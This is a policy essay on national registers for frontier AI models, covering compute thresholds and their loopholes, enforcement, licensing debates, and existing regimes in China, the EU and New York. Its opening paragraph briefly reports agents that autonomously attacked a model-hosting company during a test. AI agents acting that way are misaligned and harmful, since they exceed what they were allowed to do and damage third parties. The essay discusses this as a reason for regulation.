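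The case for waiting until release to register a model has become weaker. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A short notice at the start of a large training run, with a contact and a description of the security measures, would take a developer little effort. The full entry could still wait until release.

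After filing, developers would check their entries twice a year and either confirm or correct them, because a developer might relax the security around an old model or open it to new customers without releasing a new version. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on frontier development, which McKernon and colleagues considered a constant burden for little extra information. Entries updated only once a year would go out of date. Six months is reasonable for most fields, but developers should immediately report changes to the emergency contact, the list of cloud providers and the model's open-source status, because officials rely on those in an emergency.

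Developers release many versions of a model, and a full entry for each would overload the register. Under the proposal, a developer could group versions into a family and give full details only for the most capable. A new version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the previous best by about 20% in parameters, compute or training data, or in a test of a dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would only add its name. For Model A, a new version would need a full entry at a little over 480 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens or 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family.

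To stop developers from putting all their models in one family, the proposal makes every model in a family meet the requirements for its most capable model. A developer would therefore keep a small, harmless model separate from a powerful one that needs strict security.

The 20% rule has two weaknesses. If officials compare each version with the one before, a developer could release three in a row, each with 15% more compute, and never file a new full entry, although the third would have used 52% more than the version in the register. Legislators should require comparison with the last full entry instead. Brief further training can also add a dangerous skill without much extra compute or data. Only the test of abilities would catch that, and reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist in 2024, according to the proposal.

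### What the public could see

Only approved officials could read the entries. Anyone else could search a public list to see whether a developer had registered a particular model. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares this to the tax system, where the government sees commercial details that the public does not. Hadfield would leave public transparency to other laws.

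McKernon and colleagues would also give developers a digital certificate and a logo to show customers, and at one point they call this a "stamp of approval". That would be a mistake because it could mislead customers, which is why the FDA objects to registration certificates for medical devices. An identifier that customers can look up would serve the same purpose with less risk.

### Making customers check

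The proposal's main means of enforcement is a ban on businesses using any model that has to be registered but isn't. Suppose a bank wants to use Model A. Its purchasing staff look the model up on the public list, and its lawyers make the developer guarantee in the contract that the registration is valid. If the bank skips these steps and the model turns out to be unregistered, the bank pays a fine based on its turnover and how much it used the model. A developer that fails to register therefore loses its business customers, even if no official ever visits it.

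Governments already enforce other rules this way. Banks have to verify who their customers are, and American pharmacies have to check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. The proposal favors this over relying on inspectors because staffing limits how much inspectors can enforce, as the number of auditors does for a tax authority. Enforcement would focus on companies that build models into phones, search engines and software, since each reaches a great many people, rather than on every member of the public who uses a chatbot. Because of the rule, foreign developers would also have to register to sell to businesses in the country.

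Relying on customers to check the register fails when there is no customer, such as when a developer uses a powerful model only in-house or a criminal downloads one. Customers who do check can confirm only that an entry exists, not that it is accurate.

If a search of the public list finds nothing, the bank cannot tell whether the model is illegally unregistered or too small to need registration. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt, but a dishonest developer will sign a false guarantee. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring developers of fairly large exempt models to file a one-line declaration, which would appear on the public list.

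Developers who fail to register would also pay fines, usually set as a percentage of annual turnover, because a fixed fine large enough to ruin a small academic team would be trivial for a large company. The proposal does not set a percentage, but it cites EU data protection law, which allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover. At that rate, a company with a turnover of $20 billion would pay $800 million. A start-up with a turnover of $5 million would pay $200,000, even if investors had given it hundreds of millions to train its model. The proposal's alternative, a fixed daily fine, would deter such start-ups more effectively.

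### Hadfield's later work: suspension and agents

In her 2026 paper, Hadfield says the customers' duty would also give officials an "off-switch". If they discovered a serious risk, they could suspend a model's registration, and every business using the model would have to stop. Officials might do this when one developer reports a dangerous capability that other developers have not yet tested for.

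To make suspension fast, customers' software would have to keep checking the register, potentially each time it sent the model a request. Hadfield leaves the technical design open. If the software stopped whenever the register did not respond, a fault in a government computer could shut down lawful services across the country, but if it carried on, a suspended model could keep running until the fault was fixed. Letting the software rely on each check for an hour or so might be an acceptable compromise.

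A register that lets the government suspend a model works much like a licence, so the statute would have to specify who may suspend a model, on what evidence, and how the developer can appeal.

Hadfield also leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check that the model is registered. She considered this less pressing because open-weight models were much smaller than GPT-4 and so not at the frontier. That is a weak reason to wait if open-weight models are now only several months behind the frontier, as the Singapore Consensus estimates.

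Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents, systems that plan and act by themselves after receiving general instructions. An agent might sign a contract or order goods, and the other party needs to know whom to sue if something goes wrong. She wants the law to require a public record of who is responsible for each agent, whether a person, a company or, if legislators ever make agents legal persons, the agent itself. Officials could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law.

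In August 2026, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu published a lighter version that experts had designed at a workshop. A registry outside the government would give each agent an identifier that works like a car's number plate. A stranger could not read the owner's name from it but could ask the registry to trace the owner. The agent's profile would list the models it runs on, so an official who traced a harmful agent could then look up those models in the national register.

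The voluntary scheme would be easier to start because it needs no new law and checking an identifier would be optional, but agents built to cause harm are the least likely to join. Hadfield herself had written in February that private schemes can govern only their own members, and that protecting third parties would require public registration. The scheme is therefore better seen as a trial of the technology than as a substitute for a legal duty to register.

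### Whether to add a licence

McKernon and colleagues left licensing out because they thought safety standards were too immature to enforce. A year earlier, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed including licensing. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, dates their plan to 7 September 2023 and lists it as not enacted. The senators later drafted the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

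The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and would publish a database of models and serious failures.

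These conditions concern the company's procedures, such as whether it has a testing programme, so officials could enforce them without a reliable test of whether a model is safe or agreement on the pass mark. That weakens the objection that standards are immature, but a company could meet every condition and still release a dangerous model. The text does not mention revoking a licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for that power earlier in 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that its director had also told a House committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

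Many opponents suspected that large companies liked licensing because it would protect them. A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason (2023) argued that big firms can afford the bureaucracy and can influence the requirements to keep newcomers out. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* makes the same complaint. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that the government would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release, which could take years to establish.

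In *An FDA for AI?*, the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell examine whether governments could approve frontier models as the FDA approves drugs, on the basis of required experiments. They conclude that this method would fit the risks badly if officials applied it simplistically. In the United States, a licensing requirement would also have to be constitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, find that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs as speech, but not enough to rule out regulation.

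Some people also oppose a register because they expect a licence to follow. McKernon and colleagues deny that their proposed register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but write that it could support licensing, compulsory off switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Hadfield and colleagues likewise called registration a foundational step wherever policymakers want licences. The opponents are right that a register makes licensing easier, because officials would already know whom to license and have staff who understood the models. But a legislature would still have to vote for the licence, and a statute could explicitly bar the registrar from refusing a complete entry.

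Requiring a licence for every frontier model would be hard to justify while officials cannot say what a model must do to pass. It would be easier to justify requiring one only when a developer wants to publish the weights of a very capable model, because officials could not correct a mistaken approval by suspending the model later.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have suggested another way to deal with the lack of standards. The government would set a required outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license competing private regulators to work out the technical requirements, and each developer would choose its regulator. The government would have to supervise the regulators closely, because developers would have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient one.

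### Trade secrets, leaks, paperwork and false entries

Developers worry that a register would expose their trade secrets, so McKernon and colleagues ask for little that a competitor could use. The description of the architecture must not be detailed enough for anyone to copy the model, and developers need not reveal where their training data came from. This mostly meets the objection, but officials learn less. In Hadfield's 2026 account of the registry proposal, developers do disclose their data sources. Officials investigating a model with unexpected biological knowledge would want that information, so a sensible compromise would be to let them request it when they have a specific reason.

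A confidential register can still leak. McKernon and colleagues cite the theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office in 2015, and they excluded the location of data centres partly for this reason. But the entries they propose would still contain the developer's account of its cyber defences and of the methods that got past the model's safeguards. Collected in one place for every leading model, this information would be very useful to an attacker. A promise to keep the register secure is not enough. The main entry could hold a short summary, and officials could read the details at the developer's office or on a separate system.

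The paperwork should be light for the companies that build frontier models, because they already have most of the information and can group their versions into families. McKernon and colleagues want countries to align their requirements or recognise each other's registrations, so that developers don't have to repeat the same work. Smaller companies may find it harder if thresholds stay the same while training gets cheaper. The Stanford brief, which summarises *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), notes that many of the concerns about licensing, such as the burden on firms with fewer resources, also apply to registration. Cuéllar, who helped to propose the register in 2023, co-wrote the article. Regularly raising the thresholds and offering a shorter form would help small firms.

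False entries are the most serious of these problems because every other use officials make of the register depends on its accuracy. The proposal relies on fines and the threat of removal, and it allows margins of error of 10% for parameters and compute and 5% for training data. It does not specify who would check the entries. A developer that understated its compute by half would probably go undetected unless an employee reported it.

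Officials could catch some errors if the register also recorded the dates of the training run. Model A's clusters, working at 40% of their capacity, would need about 104 days to perform 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer reported a run of three weeks, or if Cloud B had billed it for a year, officials would know something was wrong with the entry. They would need the power to ask Cloud B for its records and a few engineers who could interpret them.

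## Choosing which models must register and finding those that do not

Developers need to be able to tell whether they must register a model, and officials need a way to identify developers that fail to register. Both depend on the registration threshold, which a legislature could base on training compute, what the model can do in tests, the developer's revenue or the field in which people will use the model.

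Training compute is the most common criterion for deciding which models must register. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the most suitable way to identify models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. They regard it as an initial filter, so officials should look at any model above the threshold, but that model may turn out to be harmless.

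### Counting the compute

For a language model of the usual design, developers estimate training compute with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weights. Model A has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but below a threshold of 10²⁶.

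For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. If Model A had used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would have taken 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and be over the EU's threshold without knowing it. A registrar could require a model to be registered whenever the threshold lies within the margin of error.

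The Commission expects developers to estimate the final figure before the main training run, because they have to plan the run and reserve the chips by then. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series from the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to the run.

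### What other thresholds would add

A capability threshold is closer to what governments worry about. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes how such a threshold could work. Testers would run a model through varied benchmarks, such as academic questions and programming tasks, and combine the scores, using statistical analysis to weight them. They would then compare the result with the score of a reference model chosen by the authority. This would identify a small model that performs like a large one. However, benchmarks become less useful once most models score near the top, and a high general score does not show that a model is dangerous.

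Tests for particular dangers have their own problems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that rewording the questions can change a model's results significantly, and that nobody can foresee every way AI might cause harm. It also cites an argument that low scores are more informative to officials than high ones. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology probably cannot help a novice make a weapon, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help.

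This objection is weaker against registration than against licensing, because a developer whose model is flagged by mistake has to fill in a form rather than give up a product. A bigger worry is that developers who test less have less to report, so the authority would need to run some tests itself.

A developer's revenue is easy to check but reveals little about its model. A well-funded start-up may have almost no revenue, and a developer that gives away its model's weights may never earn much from them. Revenue is more useful for deciding how much paperwork a registered developer should do.

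Thresholds by field would cover specialised models that general rules leave out. The Commission's 10²³ FLOP test for general-purpose models normally applies only to those that can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess or weather model trained with ten times as much compute is outside the definition. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably be outside it too, even if it could help someone design a toxin. A separate biology threshold could cover that model at a much lower level of compute. Officials should define the field by training data and tested abilities, because developers can describe a model's purpose however they like.

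Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose another trigger, the number of people a model reaches. This makes sense for harms that grow with popularity, but officials would learn the number only after release.

| Threshold | Covers | Misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models, including unreleased ones | Small models with dangerous skills | Low: chip and billing records |
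| Tested capability | Capable models of any size | Untested dangers; models still in training | High: specialist staff with access to the model |
| Developer revenue | Established companies | Well-funded start-ups; developers that give models away | Very low: audited accounts |
| High-risk field | Specialised models, such as those for biology | General models with the same skill | Moderate: inspection of training data |
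| Number of users | Popular models | Internal models; dangerous models with few users | Low for hosted models, high for downloaded ones |

A statute could require registration when a model either exceeds a compute threshold or shows a dangerous ability in testing, and it could set a lower compute threshold for models trained on specialised biological or chemical data.

Where the threshold is set matters as much as what it measures. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, counted at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP that handle the kinds of output the Commission specifies, and another 126 that might qualify. An authority could easily keep short entries for 300 models, but it could not examine them all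 closely. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues wanted a threshold above every model then deployed but low enough to include the next generation.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If it falls sixfold a year, the capability will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about 25 months in the slower case and about 15 in the faster one.

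The real rate is uncertain. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues cited estimates of a halving every eight or nine months, equivalent to a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year, which is a little slower than the threefold case. But those estimates are two years old, and improvements made after the main training run are hard to fit into a single rate. Legislators should therefore plan for a range of rates.

Leading developers are using more compute, so more models pass any fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months.

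Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones, so its threshold should rise as those models use more compute. A law meant to catch any model that could help make a biological weapon should lower its threshold as the compute needed for that ability falls, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

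So far, the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including Bengio supported a revision. The European Commission can change the threshold without reopening the AI Act, and its *General FAQ* says it must do so when technology requires it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), relying on a press report of an internal note, listed a review among the year's priorities. But in April the Commission had not committed to an update, and in September Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave the figure as 10²⁵.

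According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Koessler suggested that a government might need to revise the registration threshold as often as every couple of months. That would be hard on developers, because the rule could change in the middle of a training run. Reviewing the threshold twice a year would probably be enough, with any new threshold applying only to runs that start afterwards.

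The EU can also make exceptions to the threshold in individual cases. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it cannot use its safeguards as an argument, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model with a single dangerous skill might not meet that test, and the Commission can designate only models it knows about.

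### Capability that training compute does not measure

The short formula also leaves out the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever worked. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if Model A wrote 10 trillion tokens of attempts, this would add 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 11%. The Commission tells developers to count the compute used to generate non-public training data, including samples they discard, and by the same reasoning the compute for these attempts would count too.

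Better counting does not solve the whole problem, because a little extra training can make a model much more capable. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to benefit from more computation during use can take very little data and compute relative to the improvement it brings.

After training, a model can perform better by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that works for longer on each question. The AI Act's threshold does not count this later computation.

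*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes converting unusually heavy computation at the time of use into an equivalent amount of training compute. In its example, a thousandfold excess is equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in training compute. At that rate, Model A would count as 7.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, customers often decide how long a model works on a problem, so its developer may not know how much computation to count when registering it.

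*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a fix that is easier to apply, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and perhaps 10²⁴ for those trained to make good use of extra computation. But as more developers train their models this way, the lower number will become the general threshold.

These techniques can improve a model's abilities only so far. The same paper observed in early 2025 that many of them stopped helping after a point, so a model as capable as GPT-4 might get little benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation. Long computation also makes each answer more expensive. The expense would discourage a company with millions of customers from using this method to stay below a threshold, but not an intelligence agency with one important question.

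Distillation leaves an even larger gap. The Commission does not require a developer to count the compute that trained the teacher model. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens, a trillion of them generated by Model A. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating Model A's tokens takes another 8 × 10²³. The total is about a quarter of the EU's threshold, but the student may have acquired much of Model A's skill at breaking into networks. An authority could ask developers to report when they have trained a model mainly on the outputs of a registered one, and then test the student for whatever made the teacher dangerous.

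### Derivatives, internal models and foreign models

Under the Commission's rule for derivatives, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Model A, that limit is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that modifies Model A could therefore face a limit seven times lower just because the developer kept the figure secret.

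The Commission chose a proportion rather than a fixed amount because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the limit. Suppose a firm gets Model A's weights and trains the model on about four billion tokens of attack code and security manuals. This takes roughly 10²² FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the limit, yet it could turn a model that helps novices into one that helps professionals.

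The rule is reasonable for deciding who has to write the documentation for a new model, but a poor way to find dangerous derivatives. A duty to register any modified model with added dangers or removed safeguards would cover this firm. The entry could be short, since the Commission already limits a modifier's documentation to the changes and the new training data.

When the original developer changes a model, the Commission treats the changes as part of the same model's lifecycle and adds their compute to the total. It also counts the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer merges into its model or uses as a starting point. This narrows a loophole that Ansari describes, in which developers stay below a threshold by reusing or expanding existing models.

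Internal models present a different problem because their developers may never release them. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. An unreleased model that runs part of its developer's public chatbot service might meet this definition, but even the most capable model in the world probably would not if its developer used it only to plan research on the next model.

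Requiring companies to file a short notice when they start training would cover these models, because a large training run uses the same chips whether or not the company plans to sell the model. The company should then file the full entry once its staff start using the model for regular work, since the model may never be released.

Foreign developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have the same duties as European ones, and most must appoint a representative there. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU market but a European company builds the model into a product, that company becomes responsible for the model. It may then have to estimate the compute used in a training run it did not carry out. If nobody offers a model in the country, the authority has nobody to register and would have to learn about the model from other governments.

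### Noticing a training run that nobody declared

The largest runs are hard to hide. A leading chip of recent years, Nvidia's H100, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ in a long run. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a single chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

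At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $139 million. A cloud provider would know it had such a customer, but the authority would not unless the provider had to report it.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for the US government to require cloud providers to check the identity of customers who rent compute for advanced AI, as banks check theirs. Heim and other colleagues suggest that providers could also keep records, verify what customers report and help to enforce the rules. To help a registrar, a provider would need to find out who ultimately owns the customer and add up the chip-hours across all the customer's accounts. It would then report any customer whose total could amount to a registrable run, and officials could check the register for a matching entry.

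These checks would miss a developer that trains on its own chips. A register of data centres would cover such a developer if the owner of every large site had to report the site's computing capacity, operator and main tenants. Officials could then ask what each large site was doing and compare the answer with the model register. Capacity is a better measure than the number of chips, because a developer needs only half as many chips if each is twice as fast.

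The United States came close to collecting some of this information. Digital Watch's *US proposes mandatory reporting for advanced AI and cloud providers* describes a Commerce Department proposal to require advanced AI developers and cloud providers to report their activities to the government. The proposal followed President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump later revoked the order. Ansari was still discussing customer checks as a proposal in September 2026.

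Even if these duties existed, a developer could try to avoid them. It could split the run among ten cloud providers, each of which would see only about 2,900 chips. It could also take a year instead of 100 days, which would reduce the total number of chips needed to about 7,900. Reporting thresholds for providers should therefore be well below the registration threshold, and officials should combine the reports by owner, much as banking regulators look for large sums split into small deposits.

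Splitting a training run between distant sites used to be very inefficient because the chips have to exchange updates constantly. Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, so it suits scattered hardware better. A developer could also train in a country that requires no reports.

Developers can also escape notice by passing off training as other work, such as serving a popular chatbot, which also takes thousands of chips. A billing record does not show which of the two the chips are being used for. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests making cloud providers track very heavy use of finished models as well, but accepts that this would be more intrusive, because somebody would have to learn what the customer was doing. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests raises sharper privacy questions than monitoring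 training runs. For most customers, total usage should be enough, and officials could ask for more detail only when the totals do not match the register.

None of this would reveal the firm that trained Model A on attack code. Training it with 10²² FLOP would take 100 chips less than three days and cost about $14,000 at the same assumed price, so the job would look like thousands of ordinary rentals. The authority would have to find such a model after it appeared, by watching the sites that host downloadable models, following up incident reports and testing whatever looked suspicious. If the weights are public, officials can count the parameters and test the model's abilities, but they may still have to guess who trained it and on how many tokens.

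## Registration and notification duties already in force

Several governments already require AI developers to file information about what they build or sell. In China the filing covers a service, such as a chatbot. In the European Union it covers a model, and in New York it covers a company. These differences would matter in an emergency. Suppose officials learn one night that criminals are using Model A, the invented model from the sample register entry, to break into hospital networks. They would need to know which version is running, whose servers it is on, and a phone number that someone will answer at that hour.

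| Regime | Who files | When | What the public sees | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI | Providers of services to the public | Before launch, in practice | Service, company, province and date | Correction orders, fines, suspension of the service |
| European Union | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing they will | A list of models, with no date set for the first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
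| New York | Developers with models above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | Names of companies | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois | The same developers as in New York | From 1 January 2027, then at least yearly | Developers' own reports; audit reports from 2028 | $1,000 a day |
| California | No registration; developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP report incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Developers' own reports | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
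| US federal government | Nobody has to | Up to 30 days before release, by choice | Nothing specified | None |

### China's filing works as permission

China has run a register of algorithms since March 2022, when its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, if its algorithm has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase is vague, and in practice it covers most services where the public reads or posts content. The filing includes the company's name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of it. The rules require only ordinary registration, in which the company launches first and files within ten working days. The CAC then has 30 working days to issue a number, which the company must display on its website or app.

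Generative AI goes through a second, stricter procedure. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment as well as file the algorithm. In practice, the provider applies to the CAC's provincial office, which examines the documents and tests the service, and then waits for the national office's decision before opening the service to the public. Baidu, for example, demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after regulators had cleared it.

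The provider also has to meet minimum test scores. Under a technical document from February 2024, it had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of a sample of answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025. The Chinese name for the procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but it is a form of approval, because the regulator tests the service and can withhold the filing number.

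Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot might tell the public, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination or false information. Model A could give acceptable answers to nearly all questions testing for these risks and still be good at finding flaws in hospital software. An official therefore learns little from a filing number about whether a model is dangerous in the way the Beijing red lines describe.

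The CAC publishes a list of the generative services it has accepted, with each service's name, company, province and date. The list had 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. The separate lists of algorithms have thousands of entries. A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has filed can use a quicker procedure with the local office, but it must then display the underlying model's name and filing number. This display requirement is the most useful feature of the Chinese system in an emergency, because an official who knows only the name of a suspicious app can find the underlying model and then the company responsible for it.

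If Developer A had filed Model A in China, officials could probably identify the company within minutes, and the provincial office that handled the application would know whom to call. They might still have to ask whose servers the model runs on, because the public list does not show this. A model that a company uses only for its own research would be harder to trace, because the Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The system also has no compute threshold, so a small company's customer-service chatbot may need a filing number when a far more powerful internal model does not.

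The Chinese regulator can warn a company that fails to file an algorithm and order it to correct the failure. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. These fines are small for a large technology company, but the regulator can also suspend generative services and block foreign services that never applied. The risk of losing Chinese customers therefore gives providers a much stronger reason to file than the fines do.

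### Notification in the European Union and South Korea

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the register that McKernon and colleagues proposed, because it covers individual models. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Since developers estimate a training run's compute before it starts, they could not wait until a model's release to notify the Commission.

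The notification may contain little information. Article 52 requires the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which for most models means an estimate of training compute. It doesn't require a list of the cloud companies that run the model or a 24-hour contact number. Providers must keep fuller technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Those that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the office a report on each such model's risks by the time they release it. The AI Office can therefore learn a lot about Model A, but it has to ask the developer for some of it.

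A provider that does not notify can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the duty more force than most others in the table, at least for models the Commission knows about.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It sets no deadline for the first list, allows for the protection of trade secrets, and does not require the Commission to disclose how many notifications it has received. A national cybersecurity agency would do better to agree in advance on how to access the AI Office's confidential records than to rely on the public list in an emergency.

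The AI Act creates a separate database for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers will have to register most of these systems before putting them on the market. They will have to give a contact address, the system's purpose, the countries where it is available and whether they have withdrawn or recalled it. The public will be able to read most entries, though not those on policing, migration and border control. These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems.

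The database lists high-risk AI systems, not the general-purpose models they are built on. A recruitment tool built on Model A would appear in it, but Model A would not, and the prescribed fields do not include the name of the underlying model. If Model A turned out to be dangerous, officials could not search the database for every high-risk system that depended on it. Adding a field for the underlying model would fix this, and China already requires much the same information from apps built on filed models.

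South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes a narrower duty. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must assess and reduce the systems' risks and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These results might help the ministry judge whether a system is dangerous, but Model A is too small to be covered. The government also promised companies at least a year before it would start imposing fines.

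### New York registers companies

New York opened a registration portal for large AI developers on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January 2027 to register, the day the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates her signature on the final version to 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's law, and legislators dropped a ban on deploying models that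 posed an unreasonable risk.

A developer must register if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and if it and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Model A falls below the compute threshold, so Developer A would not have to register however much it earned. Suppose instead that criminals are using a successor, Model B, which took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that Developer A now earns $600 million a year.

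New York's register would identify AI developers but not their models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a "disclosure statement" with the developer's name, its head office and New York addresses, its main owners and three contacts. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a listed company must name only owners of 50% or more. The developer must file a new statement if ownership of a model changes hands, even though the statement doesn't have to include the models' names, their size or the cloud platforms that run them.

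The three contacts are the most useful part in an emergency. They must answer inquiries from other government bodies as well as the state, so a federal official could call them about Model B. But the public list omits their details, so the official would first have to reach someone in New York who could look them up. The Act does not require any of the three to be available at night.

The responsible office may not be available then either. It is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported the appointment in late September, less than two months before the portal opened. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will support DIGIT by testing advanced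 systems and helping to review developers' safety plans. Large developers will share the cost of running the scheme.

New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. This could be read as a licence, but the Act gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a complete statement and sets no test that the developer must pass, so the comparison with China is weak. Spangler reports that the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", but the Act does not mention one.

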